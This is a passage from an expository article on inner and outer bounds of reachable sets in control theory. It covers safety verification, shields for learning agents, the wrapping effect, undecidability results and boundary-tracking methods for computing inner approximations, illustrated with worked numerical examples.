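# Inner and Outer Bounds on Reachable Sets, and What the Gap Between Them Proves

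## What do an inner and an outer bound on a reachable set each prove?

Reachability analysis studies which states a system can get into, given where it may start and what may act on it. Engineers use it to check that a controller keeps an aircraft, a power grid or an insulin pump away from dangerous conditions, and to find out whether a robot can get to its goal. The reachable set is the set of all states the system can be in at a given time. For most systems of practical interest, nobody can compute this set exactly, so software computes an outer bound, which is proved to contain the reachable set, or an inner bound, which is proved to lie inside it.

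### States, inputs, sets and tubes

Take a car braking towards a wall. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, here the distance to the wall and the speed. A *differential equation* gives the rate at which the state changes: the distance shrinks at a rate equal to the speed, and the speed falls at a rate that depends on the brakes and the road. The *control* is the input that the driver or an automatic controller chooses, such as the pressure on the brake pedal. The *disturbance* is an input that the controller does not choose and must withstand, such as a slippery patch. In symbols,

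$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, d),$$

where $x$ is the state, $\dot{x}$ its rate of change, $u$ a control from an allowed set $U$, and $d$ a disturbance from a known set $D$. The *initial set* $X_0$ contains every state in which the car might begin. It is a set and not a single point because nobody knows the starting distance and speed exactly.

Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define the forward reachable set for a system whose only input is a disturbance $w$ with values in a set $W$. Write $\xi(t; x_0, w)$ for the state at time $t$ of a system that started at $x_0$ and experienced $w$ along the way. Then

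$$R(t) = \{\, \xi(t; x_0, w) \;:\; x_0 \in X_0,\ w(s) \in W \text{ for all } s \le t \,\}.$$

For a car with a fixed braking rule, $R(2)$ is the set of distance-and-speed pairs that are possible after two seconds. The *reachable tube* up to a horizon $T$ is the union of $R(t)$ over all times from 0 to $T$. Althoff and colleagues use "reachable set" for both objects, but the difference matters for safety. A drone may cross a forbidden zone between one and two seconds into its flight and be clear of it by three seconds, so checking $R(3)$ alone would miss the crossing.

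A *backward* reachable set contains the states from which the system reaches a given target. Any moving car can hit the wall if nobody brakes, but far fewer are so close and so fast that they hit it however hard the driver brakes. Anyone reporting a backward set must therefore state who controls the inputs and for what purpose. Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, calls a backward set maximal if the input is chosen to bring as many states as possible to the target, and minimal if the set contains only the states that reach the target whatever the input does.

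The choice decides which safety questions a set can answer. If the inputs may do their worst, Mitchell proves, then forward and backward sets and tubes all give the right answer, provided that one checks the sets at every time up to the horizon. If the question is whether some input can *keep* the system safe, only the minimal backward tube always answers it correctly. Minimal backward sets, taken one instant at a time, can miss a collision. At each instant there may be some input that has the vehicle clear of the obstacle, either still short of it or already out on the far side, although every input takes the vehicle through it at some moment. (When a control and a disturbance are both present, the order in which they choose matters too.)

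### What each bound can settle

The exact set is out of reach for a deep reason. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, recall a result of Asarin, Maler and Pnueli on systems that move at constant velocity inside each region of space and change velocity only at the borders. With three or more variables, the question whether such a system can reach a given state is already undecidable: no algorithm answers it correctly in every case in a finite number of steps. Approximations are the way out, but a proof can rest on an approximation only if the direction of its error is known. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis*, give the standard definitions. An outer bound $O(t)$ and an inner bound $I(t)$ satisfy

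$$I(t) \subseteq R(t) \subseteq O(t).$$

The empty set is always a valid inner bound and the whole state space is always a valid outer bound, so knowing only that a bound is valid reveals little about the reachable set.

An outer bound can prove that a system avoids unsafe states. If $O(t)$ contains no unsafe state at any time up to the horizon, then neither does $R(t)$. If $O(t)$ does contain an unsafe state, $R(t)$ may still contain none, which is why *Power System CBFs* (2026), a work on verifying controllers for electricity grids, describes a certificate of this kind as "sound and one-sided". Chen and Sankaranarayanan give an example with two settings of an automatic insulin pump. For one setting, an outer bound proved that the modelled patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For the other, the tool could not prove this limit. That setting may be unsafe, or it may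 be safe and the bound too loose to show it.

An inner bound can prove a violation. The system can reach every state in $I(t)$, so a single unsafe state in $I(t)$ proves that the system is unsafe. If $O(t)$ overlaps the unsafe set but $I(t)$ does not, the bounds don't settle whether the system is safe. The verifier in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) tightens both bounds until the outer one proves the specification or the inner one refutes it.

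The kind of bound needed to prove that a system reaches a goal depends on whether the analysis runs forwards or backwards. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) study systems whose controller is a fixed neural network, so that only the disturbance is free. They separate the states that *may* reach a target, for at least one disturbance, from the states that *must* reach it, for every disturbance. To prove avoidance, they can use an outer bound on the "may" states of the unsafe set. To prove arrival, they need an inner bound on the "must" states of the goal, since a set that is too large would include states from which some disturbance makes the system miss. On a benchmark with 20 time steps, an actuated cart, they combine the two directions by computing 15 steps forwards with outer bounds and 5 steps backwards from the target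 with inner bounds. If the forward outer bound fits inside the backward inner bound where they meet, the system reaches the goal from every initial state.

The table lists these uses and includes a row for a *shield* (or safety filter), a component that overrides a controller's action when it cannot prove the action safe.

| Question | Bound needed | The proof succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system stay out of the unsafe set, whatever the inputs do? | Outer bound on the forward reachable tube | it contains no unsafe state |
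| The same question, worked backwards | Outer bound on the states that may reach the unsafe set within the horizon | it contains no initial state |
| Can the system enter the unsafe set? | Inner bound on the forward reachable set or tube | it contains an unsafe state |
| Does a system with a fixed controller reach its goal despite every disturbance? | Outer bound on the forward reachable set at some time | it lies wholly inside the goal |
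| The same question, worked backwards | Inner bound on the states that must reach the goal | it contains the whole initial set |
| Can a controller steer this state to the goal despite every disturbance? | Inner bound on the backward reachable set, with the control helping and the disturbance hindering | it contains the state |
| May a shield let this action through? | Inner bound on the states from which the controller can stay safe | the next state lies in it for every disturbance |
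| Is this state beyond saving? | Inner bound on the states doomed to become unsafe | it contains the state |

### Doomed states and safe states

The last two rows contain a reversal that regularly confuses newcomers. Shield designers often compute the doomed states and treat all others as safe. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the usual target of this computation, the backward reachable tube of the unsafe set, which contains every initial state from which the trajectory ends in the unsafe set no matter which control one chooses. If there is also a disturbance, a state is doomed when no policy can keep the system out of the unsafe set under the worst disturbance. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) calls the set of these states the "avoid set".

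Taking complements turns an outer bound into an inner bound, and vice versa. If $B$ is the true set of doomed states and $\hat{B}$ is an outer bound on it, then $B \subseteq \hat{B}$, so every state outside $\hat{B}$ is safe. The complement of $\hat{B}$ is therefore an inner bound on the set of safe states. The same result can appear in the literature as an inner or an outer bound, depending on whether the paper is about the safe states or the doomed ones.

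Mitchell uses a system simple enough to check this by hand. A point moves to the right at one unit per second and can steer up or down at up to one unit per second. An obstacle four units tall stands in its path. The doomed states in front of the obstacle form a triangle with an area of 4. Its base is the obstacle's face, and its tip lies two units in front of the middle, because a point heading for the middle needs two seconds to steer clear. If a cautious engineer assumes half the real steering speed, the triangle extends four units from the obstacle and its area doubles to 8. This larger triangle contains the true one, so it is an outer bound on the doomed states, and the region outside it and the obstacle is an inner bound on the safe states. The region between the two triangles, with an area of 4, is safe but is left out of the calculated safe set.

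### Shields and invariant sets

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it try actions and rewarding the good ones, which is unsafe when a bad action could crash it into a wall. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes how a classical shield deals with this. The shield checks the action the agent picks against a list of actions allowed in the current state. If the action is on the list, the shield executes it, and otherwise it substitutes one that is. The shield needs a model of the environment but no information about how the agent works.

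A shield that blocks only the actions that cause an immediate crash is not enough. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that some states obey every constraint now but lead to a violation that no control can prevent. For example, a car one metre from the wall at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. The shield must therefore keep the system inside a *controlled invariant set*, a set of safe states in which some allowed control can always keep the system. For the car, one such set contains every state short of the wall with zero speed, where the driver keeps the brake on. This set is valid, but a shield built on it would never let the car move.

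A larger controlled invariant set allows the system to operate in more states. The largest is the *maximal controlled invariant set*, also called the viability kernel, and no controller can guarantee safety from outside it. It contains exactly the states that remain after removing the unsafe states and the doomed ones, if "doomed" covers an unlimited horizon. With a finite horizon, the system can stay safe from the remaining states for that long, but not necessarily longer.

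A shield that has the exact safe set can be *maximally permissive*, a term Heck and colleagues use for a shield that never blocks an agent whose behaviour already satisfies the safety specification. In practice, computing the exact set usually takes too much computation. Schoellig and colleagues note that Hamilton–Jacobi methods, which solve an equation on a grid over the state space, approximate the maximal set but need computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Barrier functions, which certify a safe region through a condition on each single step, need less computation but generally give only an inner bound on the maximal set. A shield built on that inner bound blocks an agent that tries to enter the strip between the two triangles, although a way round the obstacle exists. Each such refusal lowers the shield's *permissiveness*, the share of truly safe behaviour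 that it allows. A shield built on an outer bound on the safe states would be unsafe because it would admit some doomed states.

The set that a shield enforces must also be controlled invariant, and not every inner bound on the safe states is. In the steering example, suppose the rectangle that just encloses the true triangle replaces it. Everything outside the rectangle and the obstacle is still safe, but a point slightly ahead of the middle of the rectangle's front edge has no permitted move, because every steering choice carries it into the rectangle. The region outside the larger triangle is controlled invariant, because steering at half speed is enough to stay there.

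A shield can be too cautious even when its bounds on the reachable set are tight. Heck and colleagues prove that if the specification tolerates a bad outcome with some probability, a shield cannot always be both safe and maximally permissive, even with a perfect model. In their example, chance sends the agent down one of two branches, and the allowed probability of harm is one half. A policy that plans a risky action in only one branch is acceptable, but planning risky actions in both makes harm certain. The shield observes only the branch the agent is in, so it must sometimes block a policy that was safe as a whole.

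### Measuring the gap

An inner bound also gives an upper limit on how conservative an outer bound is. Because $I \subseteq R \subseteq O$, every unreachable state in $O$ lies in $O \setminus I$. Three measures of this region are common, and they can give quite different rankings for the same pair of sets.

The *width ratio* is the width of the inner bound divided by the width of a reference set, both measured along the same coordinate. If an inner bound on a car's speed runs from 12 to 15 m/s and the reference runs from 11 to 16 m/s, the ratio is 3/5 = 0.6. Authors often report the smallest ratio over all coordinates. Ren and colleagues obtained minimum width ratios between 0.65 and 0.96 on seven benchmarks with 2 to 12 state variables, compared with 0.34 to 0.90 for an existing method in the software toolbox CORA. Their reference set was the smallest box around 1,000 simulated end states,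 which is not a proved outer bound. A finite sample tends to miss the extremes, so the box is narrower than the true set and the ratios are somewhat high. The ratios are still a fair way to compare the two methods, but they don't prove how close either inner bound is to the true set.

The *volume ratio* is the volume of the inner bound divided by that of the reference set. A square with sides of 0.9 inside a square with sides of 1 has a volume ratio of 0.81. With the same 0.9 along each of twelve coordinates, the ratio falls to about 0.28. The volume ratio also reflects differences in shape that widths miss. A diamond whose corners touch the middles of a square's sides has a width ratio of 1 in both coordinates but a volume ratio of one half.

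The *Hausdorff distance* between two sets is the greatest distance from a point of either set to the nearest point of the other. For the speed intervals above, 12 to 15 inside 11 to 16, it is 1 m/s. Wetzlinger and colleagues' algorithm adjusts its own settings until the distance between the outer bound and the exact reachable set is within a limit the user sets. When the exact set $R$ is unknown, the distance between the outer bound $O$ and the inner bound $I$ gives an upper limit on the distance between $O$ and $R$, because $R$ contains $I$. Unlike the two ratios, the Hausdorff distance has units, and in a state that mixes metres with metres per second its value depends on how one scales them.

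## Why is a reachable set harder to bound from inside than from outside?

An outer bound is correct if no trajectory ends outside it. An inner bound is correct only if every point in it is the end of some trajectory, so a proof has to show that certain equations have solutions. Goubault and Putot (2021), in *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems*, call this the "harder problem" and note that fewer methods exist for it. Inner bounds are harder in most practical computations, because an error that only loosens an outer bound can leave an inner bound empty. Over an unlimited time horizon, however, the outer bound can be impossible to tighten.

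### Two claims with opposite quantifiers

Take a system with no inputs. Its *flow map* $\varphi$ is the function that takes an initial state to the state a fixed time later, and the reachable set at that time consists of all values $\varphi(x)$ for $x$ in the initial set $X_0$. Goubault and Putot (2020), in *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances*, write the two claims about a candidate set $Z$ in this form:

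$$\text{outer:}\quad \forall x \in X_0\ \ \exists z \in Z:\ \varphi(x) = z$$

$$\text{inner:}\quad \forall z \in Z\ \ \exists x \in X_0:\ \varphi(x) = z$$

$Z$ is an outer bound if every initial state lands somewhere in it, and an inner bound if every point in it is reached from some initial state.

An error margin is enough to prove the outer claim. Suppose software approximates $\varphi$ with an error of at most 0.01. It can enclose the approximate values in a set, and enlarging that set by 0.01 in every direction makes it contain all the true values. The same margin does not prove the inner claim. Let $\varphi(x) = x^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, and let the approximation be $x^2 - 0.01$, which equals −0.01 at $x = 0$. Since $x^2$ is never negative, no initial state ends at −0.01. The calculation proves only that some initial state ends within 0.01 of that point.

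Proving the inner claim requires a theorem that a solution exists. With one variable, the intermediate value theorem is enough: a continuous function that lies below $z$ at one state and above $z$ at another equals $z$ somewhere in between. The argument still works with approximate values, as long as they lie more than 0.01 below and above $z$. With several variables, the proof needs results from topology, such as Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map from a box into itself maps at least one point to itself. Methods based on generalised intervals, whose arithmetic tracks the quantifiers, also prove that solutions exist, using bounds on derivatives.

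### Coordinates do not combine

Software often bounds a set one coordinate at a time, which is safe for outer bounds. If the speed always lies between 11 and 16 m/s and the distance always lies between 2 and 5 m, then the pair always lies in the rectangle formed by those two ranges.

Inner bounds on each coordinate do not always combine into an inner bound on the whole set. Let $f(x) = (x, x)$ on $[-1, 1]$. Each coordinate takes every value from −1 to 1, so $[-1, 1]$ is a correct inner bound for each coordinate, and even its exact range. But the image is only a diagonal of the square $[-1,1]^2$. The square would be an inner bound only if, for every point in it, a single $x$ produced both coordinates. No $x$ does this for the corner $(1, -1)$, because $x$ would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

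A car may be able to reach 15 m/s and to get within a metre of the wall, but never both at once. Proving each fact separately therefore doesn't prove danger. Ren and colleagues make this objection to earlier interval methods, which bound only the projections of the reachable set onto the axes, not the set itself. The same problem affects the width ratio. In the diagonal example, the coordinate-wise ratio is 1, the best possible value, even though no inner bound with any area exists.

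Goubault and Putot repair the argument by assigning every input variable to one output and requiring that each output can hit its target using only its own inputs, *whatever values the other inputs take*. By Brouwer's theorem, some choice of inputs then hits all the targets together. The function $(x, x)$ fails this test because it has two outputs and only one input to assign.

### How errors empty an inner bound

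For the equation $dx/dt = -x$ with initial set $[-1, 1]$, every trajectory decays towards zero, and the exact reachable set at time $t$ is the interval $[-e^{-t}, e^{-t}]$. Suppose a solver computes the half-width with an error of at most 0.05, and the computed value happens to be exact, though the user cannot know this. A safe outer bound adds 0.05 to the computed half-width, and a safe inner bound subtracts 0.05 from it.

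| Time | Inner half-width | True half-width | Outer half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.418 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.135 | 0.185 |
| 3 | empty | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 5 | empty | 0.007 | 0.057 |

The inner bound becomes empty at $t = \ln 20$, just before time 3. At time 5 the outer bound is about eight times too wide, but it still proves that the state lies within 0.06 of zero, which may be enough for an engineer. The derivative-based method of Goubault and Putot fails under the same condition. It gives an empty set when the uncertainty about where the centre of the initial set lands exceeds the spread that the derivative bounds guarantee. Here the uncertainty is an interval of width 0.1 and the spread is $2e^{-t}$, so this bound also becomes empty at $\ln 20$.

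Good controllers make this worse because they pull different initial states together. In this example, we get an inner bound at time 10 only if the error is below 0.00005. This is achievable with enough computation, at least for linear systems. Wetzlinger and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets any positive error limit in finite time by halving its time steps.

They also obtain their inner bounds by subtraction. If the outer bound is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true set, they keep only the points whose surrounding ball of radius $\varepsilon$ lies wholly in the outer bound. This operation, called a *Minkowski difference*, gives a valid inner bound here because the reachable set of a linear system is convex when the initial and input sets are. Without convexity, the result can include unreachable points. Suppose the true set is a thick horseshoe whose gap is narrower than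 $\varepsilon$. An outer bound may fill in the gap and still be within $\varepsilon$ of the horseshoe, and shrinking that bound by $\varepsilon$ can leave points of the gap in the result.

### The wrapping effect

So far the error has been the same at every time, but in many computations it grows. Software usually advances a set in short time steps and encloses the result of each step in a simple shape such as a box. The next step starts from the whole box, including states that the system could never reach. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) describes how this *wrapping effect* can make the computed set grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the exact set stays small.

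*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) works through a classic example by Moore, in which a square of width 0.1 travels around a circle without changing size. If the software encloses the square in a new upright box after every eighth of a turn, each box must be $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the last, because the previous box has tilted by 45 degrees. After one full turn the computed width is $0.1 \times (\sqrt{2})^8 = 1.6$. Smaller steps do not help. With a new box after every sixteenth of a turn, each step multiplies the width by about 1.31, and the width after a full turn is about 7.2.

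The box can grow even when the true set shrinks. If each step rotates the set by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%, the true set contracts toward a point, while the box grows by about 27% per step.

Wrapping also shrinks an inner bound. The largest upright square inside a square tilted by 45 degrees is $\sqrt{2}$ times narrower than the tilted one, so after one turn in eight steps the inner width is 0.1/16, or about 0.006. In this example, wrapping shrinks the inner bound by the same factor as it enlarges the outer one, but a numerical error at each step affects the inner bound more. An error of 0.01 is negligible when added to a box of width 1.6, but subtracting it from a box of width 0.006 leaves nothing.

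One remedy is to enclose the set in a shape that can turn with it, as Lohner's method does. When Zhang and Yap ran that method on Moore's example, they needed 85 small boxes to cover the square at every stage of the turn. Another remedy, for linear systems, is to compute each set directly from the initial set rather than from the previous one. Wetzlinger and colleagues do this, though it takes more computation per step.

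*Zonotopes*, each a centre point plus a sum of line segments, also rotate without error. But the number of segments grows as each step adds its error, so tools regularly replace a zonotope with a simpler one that encloses it. *RAZeR* (2026), a paper on this simplification, points out that methods that replace some of the segments with a box bring back the wrapping effect if applied repeatedly.

### Splitting the initial set

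Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region, so a common way to reduce error is to split the initial set into pieces and bound the set reachable from each one separately. The union of these outer bounds is an outer bound on the whole reachable set. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses this to tighten bounds on systems controlled by a neural network, where errors compound with every step.

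The union of inner bounds is also an inner bound, but it has gaps along the cuts, whereas outer bounds on neighbouring pieces overlap harmlessly. If $[-1, 1]$ is cut in half in the decay example and the error stays at 0.05, each half loses 0.05 at both ends, so the union has a hole of width 0.1 around zero and vanishes at time 2.3 instead of 3. Splitting helps only if the error falls faster than the width of the pieces. The error from replacing a curve with a straight line does, since halving a piece cuts that error to roughly a quarter, but a fixed numerical error does not.

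The cost grows quickly with the number of state variables. Zhang and Yap give a bound on how many sub-boxes their algorithm must process to cover the reachable set to within $\varepsilon$. It is of the order of

$$\left(\frac{2\,w\,e^{\mu H}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{n},$$

where $w$ is the width of the initial box, $H$ the time horizon, $\mu$ a bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, and $n$ the number of state variables. If the fraction in brackets equals 10, the count is of the order of 100 for two variables and a trillion for twelve. Ren and colleagues split only the boundary of the initial set, partly to avoid this cost.

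### Thin sets and sudden jumps

Some reachable sets have no interior. Zhang and Yap discuss a two-variable example by Eijgenraam in which $x$ stays constant and $y$ grows at the rate $x^2$. The initial set is the segment of the $x$-axis from −1 to 1. After one unit of time, the reachable set is the arc $y = x^2$, which has no area, so no box of positive area is an inner bound. Their algorithm still covers the arc from outside as closely as the user asks, with 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for a tolerance of 0.02.

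Engineers create such sets whenever they treat one initial quantity, such as a car's speed, as known exactly and leave another uncertain. The initial set is then flat, with zero volume, and its volume stays zero in a smooth system without inputs. An input that varies over time can give the set volume. For example, a vehicle with adjustable acceleration can reach a whole region of positions and speeds from a single starting position and speed.

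Jumps cause a different problem because they break the continuity that existence proofs depend on. Let $f(x) = x$ for negative $x$ and $f(x) = x + 1$ otherwise, on $[-1, 1]$. The function takes the values −1 and 2 but never 0.5. The interval $[-1, 2]$ is a correct outer bound, but anyone who assumed continuity would wrongly conclude that it is also an inner bound.

Jumps arise in *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes, like a bouncing ball. *Computability of finite-time reachable sets for hybrid systems* (Collins and Lygeros, 2005) describes a point that starts at height $s$, sinks by one unit and returns to $s$ after two seconds. While its height is 1 or less, the point may jump up by one unit. If it starts at exactly 2, it touches height 1 for an instant, so it can end at 2 or at 3. If it starts at 2.0001, it never gets low enough to jump, so it can only end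 at 2.0001. A computer given the starting height only to finite precision can therefore never confirm from inside that 3 is reachable.

If the point may instead jump only while strictly below 1, it cannot end at 3 when it starts from exactly 2. But it can end at 2.9999 when it starts from 1.9999, so the computer can never compute an outer bound that excludes 3. Collins and Lygeros prove that, under suitable conditions, outer bounds can converge to the exact set if the regions that allow jumps include their borders, and inner approximations can converge if those regions exclude them. In general, neither type of system allows both. They note that for systems without jumps, the finite-time problem is usually computable from both sides.

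### How far the word "harder" holds

With no time limit, neither kind of bound can settle every case, because exact reachability is undecidable. As Blanc (2026) recalls in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, for any computer program one can build a dynamical system that simulates it and reaches a certain state exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts.

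A "yes" is easier to confirm than a "no", because it can always be confirmed by running the system until it reaches the target. If every "no" could also be confirmed, running both procedures side by side would decide every case, which is impossible. Any algorithm that works by tightening outer bounds must therefore fail to prove some safe systems safe.

*On the Computability of Reachable and Invariant Sets* (Collins, 2005) gives an example with the rule $x \mapsto \epsilon + x + x^2 - 9x^4$, starting from $x = -1/4$. If $\epsilon = 0$, the state rises towards 0 but never passes it. For any positive $\epsilon$, the state passes 0 and climbs beyond 1/3. When $\epsilon = 0$, a computer that has $\epsilon$ only to finite precision can therefore never rule out the climb. Collins proves that in general one can approximate the reachable set from below as closely as desired, but not from above. The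 approximations from below identify regions that the reachable set touches, but does not necessarily fill. Collins obtains regions that lie wholly inside the reachable set when each step can send a state to any point of an open region, as when a disturbance can push it in every direction.

The best outer bound a computer can approach in general is the *chain-reachable set*, which contains every state the system can reach if arbitrarily small noise disturbs each step. Reachability becomes decidable for systems in which such noise does not change which states are reachable. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) suggests that undecidability is in this sense an "artifact of the theory".

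Not every system is robust in this way. In *A Necessary Condition on Chain Reachable Robustness of Dynamical Systems* (2020), Fitzsimmons and Liu looked for a practical test that would guarantee this robustness but did not find one. They proved that a continuous system on a bounded, closed and connected set of states can have it only if all the system's resting points are stable. A damped pendulum fails this condition because, when balanced upright, it stays there forever without noise but falls with the slightest amount. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) also reports that some polynomial differential equations simulate computer programs despite small errors.

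Over a finite horizon, the hard part of finding an inner bound is proving that every state in a region is reachable. One exact trajectory gives one reachable state, which is a valid inner bound with zero volume. A simulated trajectory has numerical error, but if a small box is proved to contain its true end point and the whole box is unsafe, then the system is unsafe. The box is an outer bound on a single trajectory, so this proof doesn't need to show that a trajectory exists to each state in the box. Sampling more trajectories adds points but never fills a region. Shielding requires a region because a disturbance will almost never leave the system exactly on a sampled point.

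## How does tracking only the edge of the initial set give an inner bound?

When a system follows a differential equation without inputs, the boundary of its initial set moves to the boundary of its reachable set, and the states inside stay inside. Software can therefore use only outer bounds to enclose the moving boundary, then look for a region that the enclosure surrounds. Every state in that region is reachable. Researchers have used this *set-boundary* method to compute inner bounds for nonlinear systems with up to twelve state variables.

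### Why the boundary stays the boundary

The method relies on the flow map $\varphi$ being a *homeomorphism*, which means that it is continuous, never sends two states to the same place, and has a continuous inverse. This holds if the trajectories of $\dot{x} = f(x)$ exist for the whole period and $f$ is *locally Lipschitz*, meaning that near any state, the rates of change at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. The Lipschitz condition ensures that exactly one trajectory passes through each state, so trajectories never merge, and running time backwards undoes $\varphi$. It does not ensure that trajectories exist for the whole period, since some locally Lipschitz equations send the state to infinity in finite time.

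Take a state $x$ strictly inside the initial set $X_0$, so that a small ball around $x$ also lies in $X_0$. Let $y = \varphi(x)$. Running time backwards from $y$ leads to $x$, and by continuity, running it backwards from any state close enough to $y$ leads into the ball. All those nearby states are therefore reachable, so $y$ lies strictly inside the reachable set. A boundary state of the reachable set can thus only come from a boundary state of $X_0$. The same argument with time reversed shows that boundary states of $X_0$ end up only on the boundary. If $X_0$ is closed and bounded, this gives

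$$\partial R(t) = \varphi(\partial X_0),$$

where $\partial$ denotes the boundary of a set.

Zhang and Yap derive the result from Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem, which applies to every continuous one-to-one map between spaces of the same dimension. The equation can fail if the map is not one-to-one. For example, the function $x^2$ maps the interval $[-1, 2]$ to $[0, 4]$. It sends the endpoints $-1$ and $2$ to $1$ and $4$, so the endpoint $0$ of the image comes from a point inside the initial interval, where the function changes from decreasing to increasing.

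### From an enclosed boundary to reachable states

The boundary of a reachable set is as hard to compute exactly as the set itself, but an enclosure of the boundary is enough to give an inner bound. Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám (2014), in *Under-approximate Flowpipes for Non-linear Continuous Systems*, prove the theorem behind the method. Let $B$ be any set that contains $\partial R(t)$. If a connected set $C$ does not intersect $B$ and contains at least one state in $R(t)$, then $C$ lies inside $R(t)$.

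To see why, suppose that $C$ contained a reachable state $p$ and an unreachable state $q$. Walk from $p$ to $q$ along a path that stays in $C$. The walk starts inside the reachable set and finishes outside it, so it must cross the boundary somewhere. The crossing point lies in $B$, but $C$ does not touch $B$, so no such path can exist. (This assumes that a path joins any two points of $C$, which holds for all the shapes in this section. A slightly more general argument covers every connected set.)

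Both conditions on $C$ are necessary. A set that misses $B$ could lie entirely outside the reachable set, so $C$ must contain a known reachable state. It must also be connected, because otherwise one piece could contain that state while another lay outside the reachable set.

The decay equation $\dot{x} = -x$ with initial set $[-1, 1]$ is a simple example. The boundary consists of the two points −1 and 1. At time 2 they have moved to about −0.135 and 0.135, and a solver with an error of 0.05 places the right one between 0.085 and 0.185. Zero is reachable because a trajectory that starts there stays there. Every number between −0.085 and 0.085 is therefore reachable, which is the same inner bound that subtracting the error gave. Both bounds vanish when the enclosures of the two end points meet in the middle, so tracking the boundary still requires an error smaller than the set.

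The method has two advantages with more variables. First, it does not require the reachable set to be convex. If the set is shaped like a horseshoe, the method cannot include the gap in the inner bound, whereas shrinking an outer bound by a fixed distance can. Second, the boundary can be split into pieces without leaving holes in the inner bound, because the enclosures of neighbouring pieces can overlap harmlessly.

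### The algorithm on a two-dimensional example

Kochdumper and Althoff (2020), in *Computing Non-Convex Inner-Approximations of Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Continuous Systems*, turn the theorem into four steps:

1. Compute an outer bound on the whole reachable set.
2. Compute an enclosure $B$ of the image of the initial set's boundary.
3. Shrink the outer bound until it no longer touches $B$. Call the result $C$.
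4. Run time backwards from the centre of $C$ and check that the trajectory ends in the initial set.

The fourth step supplies the one reachable state that the theorem requires. An ordinary simulation is not a proof, and Kochdumper and Althoff note that a formal guarantee requires a solver that encloses its own numerical error.

Their example has two state variables:

$$\dot{x}_1 = \frac{x_2}{2} + 5, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = \frac{x_1}{200}\bigl(100 - x_1(10 + x_2)\bigr) + 5.$$

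The initial set is the square $[-1,1] \times [-1,1]$, and the question is where the system can be after one second. They describe the answer with a *polynomial zonotope*. Each line segment of an ordinary zonotope has a multiplier $\alpha_i$ that ranges from −1 to 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the multipliers, so its sides can bend. The outer bound contains all points of the form

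$$x_1 = 6.39 + 1.06\alpha_1 + 0.50\alpha_2 - 0.02\alpha_1^2 - 0.01\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 0.05\alpha_3,$$

$$x_2 = 5.60 + 0.08\alpha_1 + 0.92\alpha_2 - 0.07\alpha_1^2 - 0.06\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 0.04\alpha_4.$$

The multipliers $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the coordinates of the initial state, while $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_4$ account for the computation's error. The second step therefore takes little extra computation. The top side of the initial square contains the states with $\alpha_2 = 1$, so substituting 1 for $\alpha_2$ in the formulas gives an enclosure of that side's image without solving another differential equation. Doing this for all four sides gives the whole of $B$.

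For the third step, Kochdumper and Althoff keep the formulas but restrict the ranges of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. For each side in turn, the algorithm finds an interval containing every multiplier value at which the candidate touches that side's enclosure, and cuts this interval off.

| Side of the initial square | Values cut off | Range of $\alpha_1$ afterwards | Range of $\alpha_2$ afterwards |
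|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1 = 1$ | $\alpha_1$ from 0.84 to 1 | $[-1, 0.84]$ | $[-1, 1]$ |
| $\alpha_1 = -1$ | $\alpha_1$ from −1 to −0.84 | $[-0.84, 0.84]$ | $[-1, 1]$ |
| $\alpha_2 = 1$ | $\alpha_2$ from 0.85 to 1 | $[-0.84, 0.84]$ | $[-1, 0.85]$ |
| $\alpha_2 = -1$ | $\alpha_2$ from −1 to −0.84 | $[-0.84, 0.84]$ | $[-0.84, 0.85]$ |

The candidate $C$ consists of the points that the remaining ranges produce without the error terms. Its centre, (6.40, 5.60), corresponds to multipliers very close to zero, so the backward trajectory from there should end near the middle of the initial square. $C$ is about 0.81 times as wide as the outer bound along both coordinates. The remaining ranges cover about 71% of the area of the original square of multipliers.

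The outer bound supplies only the starting shape of $C$. The proof uses the enclosure of the boundary and the check on the centre, so any other way of guessing $C$ would work, as long as $C$ is connected. Polynomial zonotopes are always connected because they are continuous images of a box.

### Proving that a candidate is connected

Connectedness was harder to establish in the method of Chen and colleagues, which describes the initial set by polynomial inequalities $p_i(x) \le 0$. A state is reachable at time $t$ exactly when its backward trajectory ends at a state that satisfies all of them. The method approximates the backward flow map by a *Taylor model*, a polynomial plus an interval that contains the error. This gives a polynomial $q_i$ and error limits $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ for each inequality. The states where $q_i(x) + \ell_i \le 0$ for every $i$ form an outer bound. The candidate for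 an inner bound is the set where $q_i(x) + u_i \le 0$ for every $i$, with $u_i$ raised slightly so that the set misses the boundary of the reachable set.

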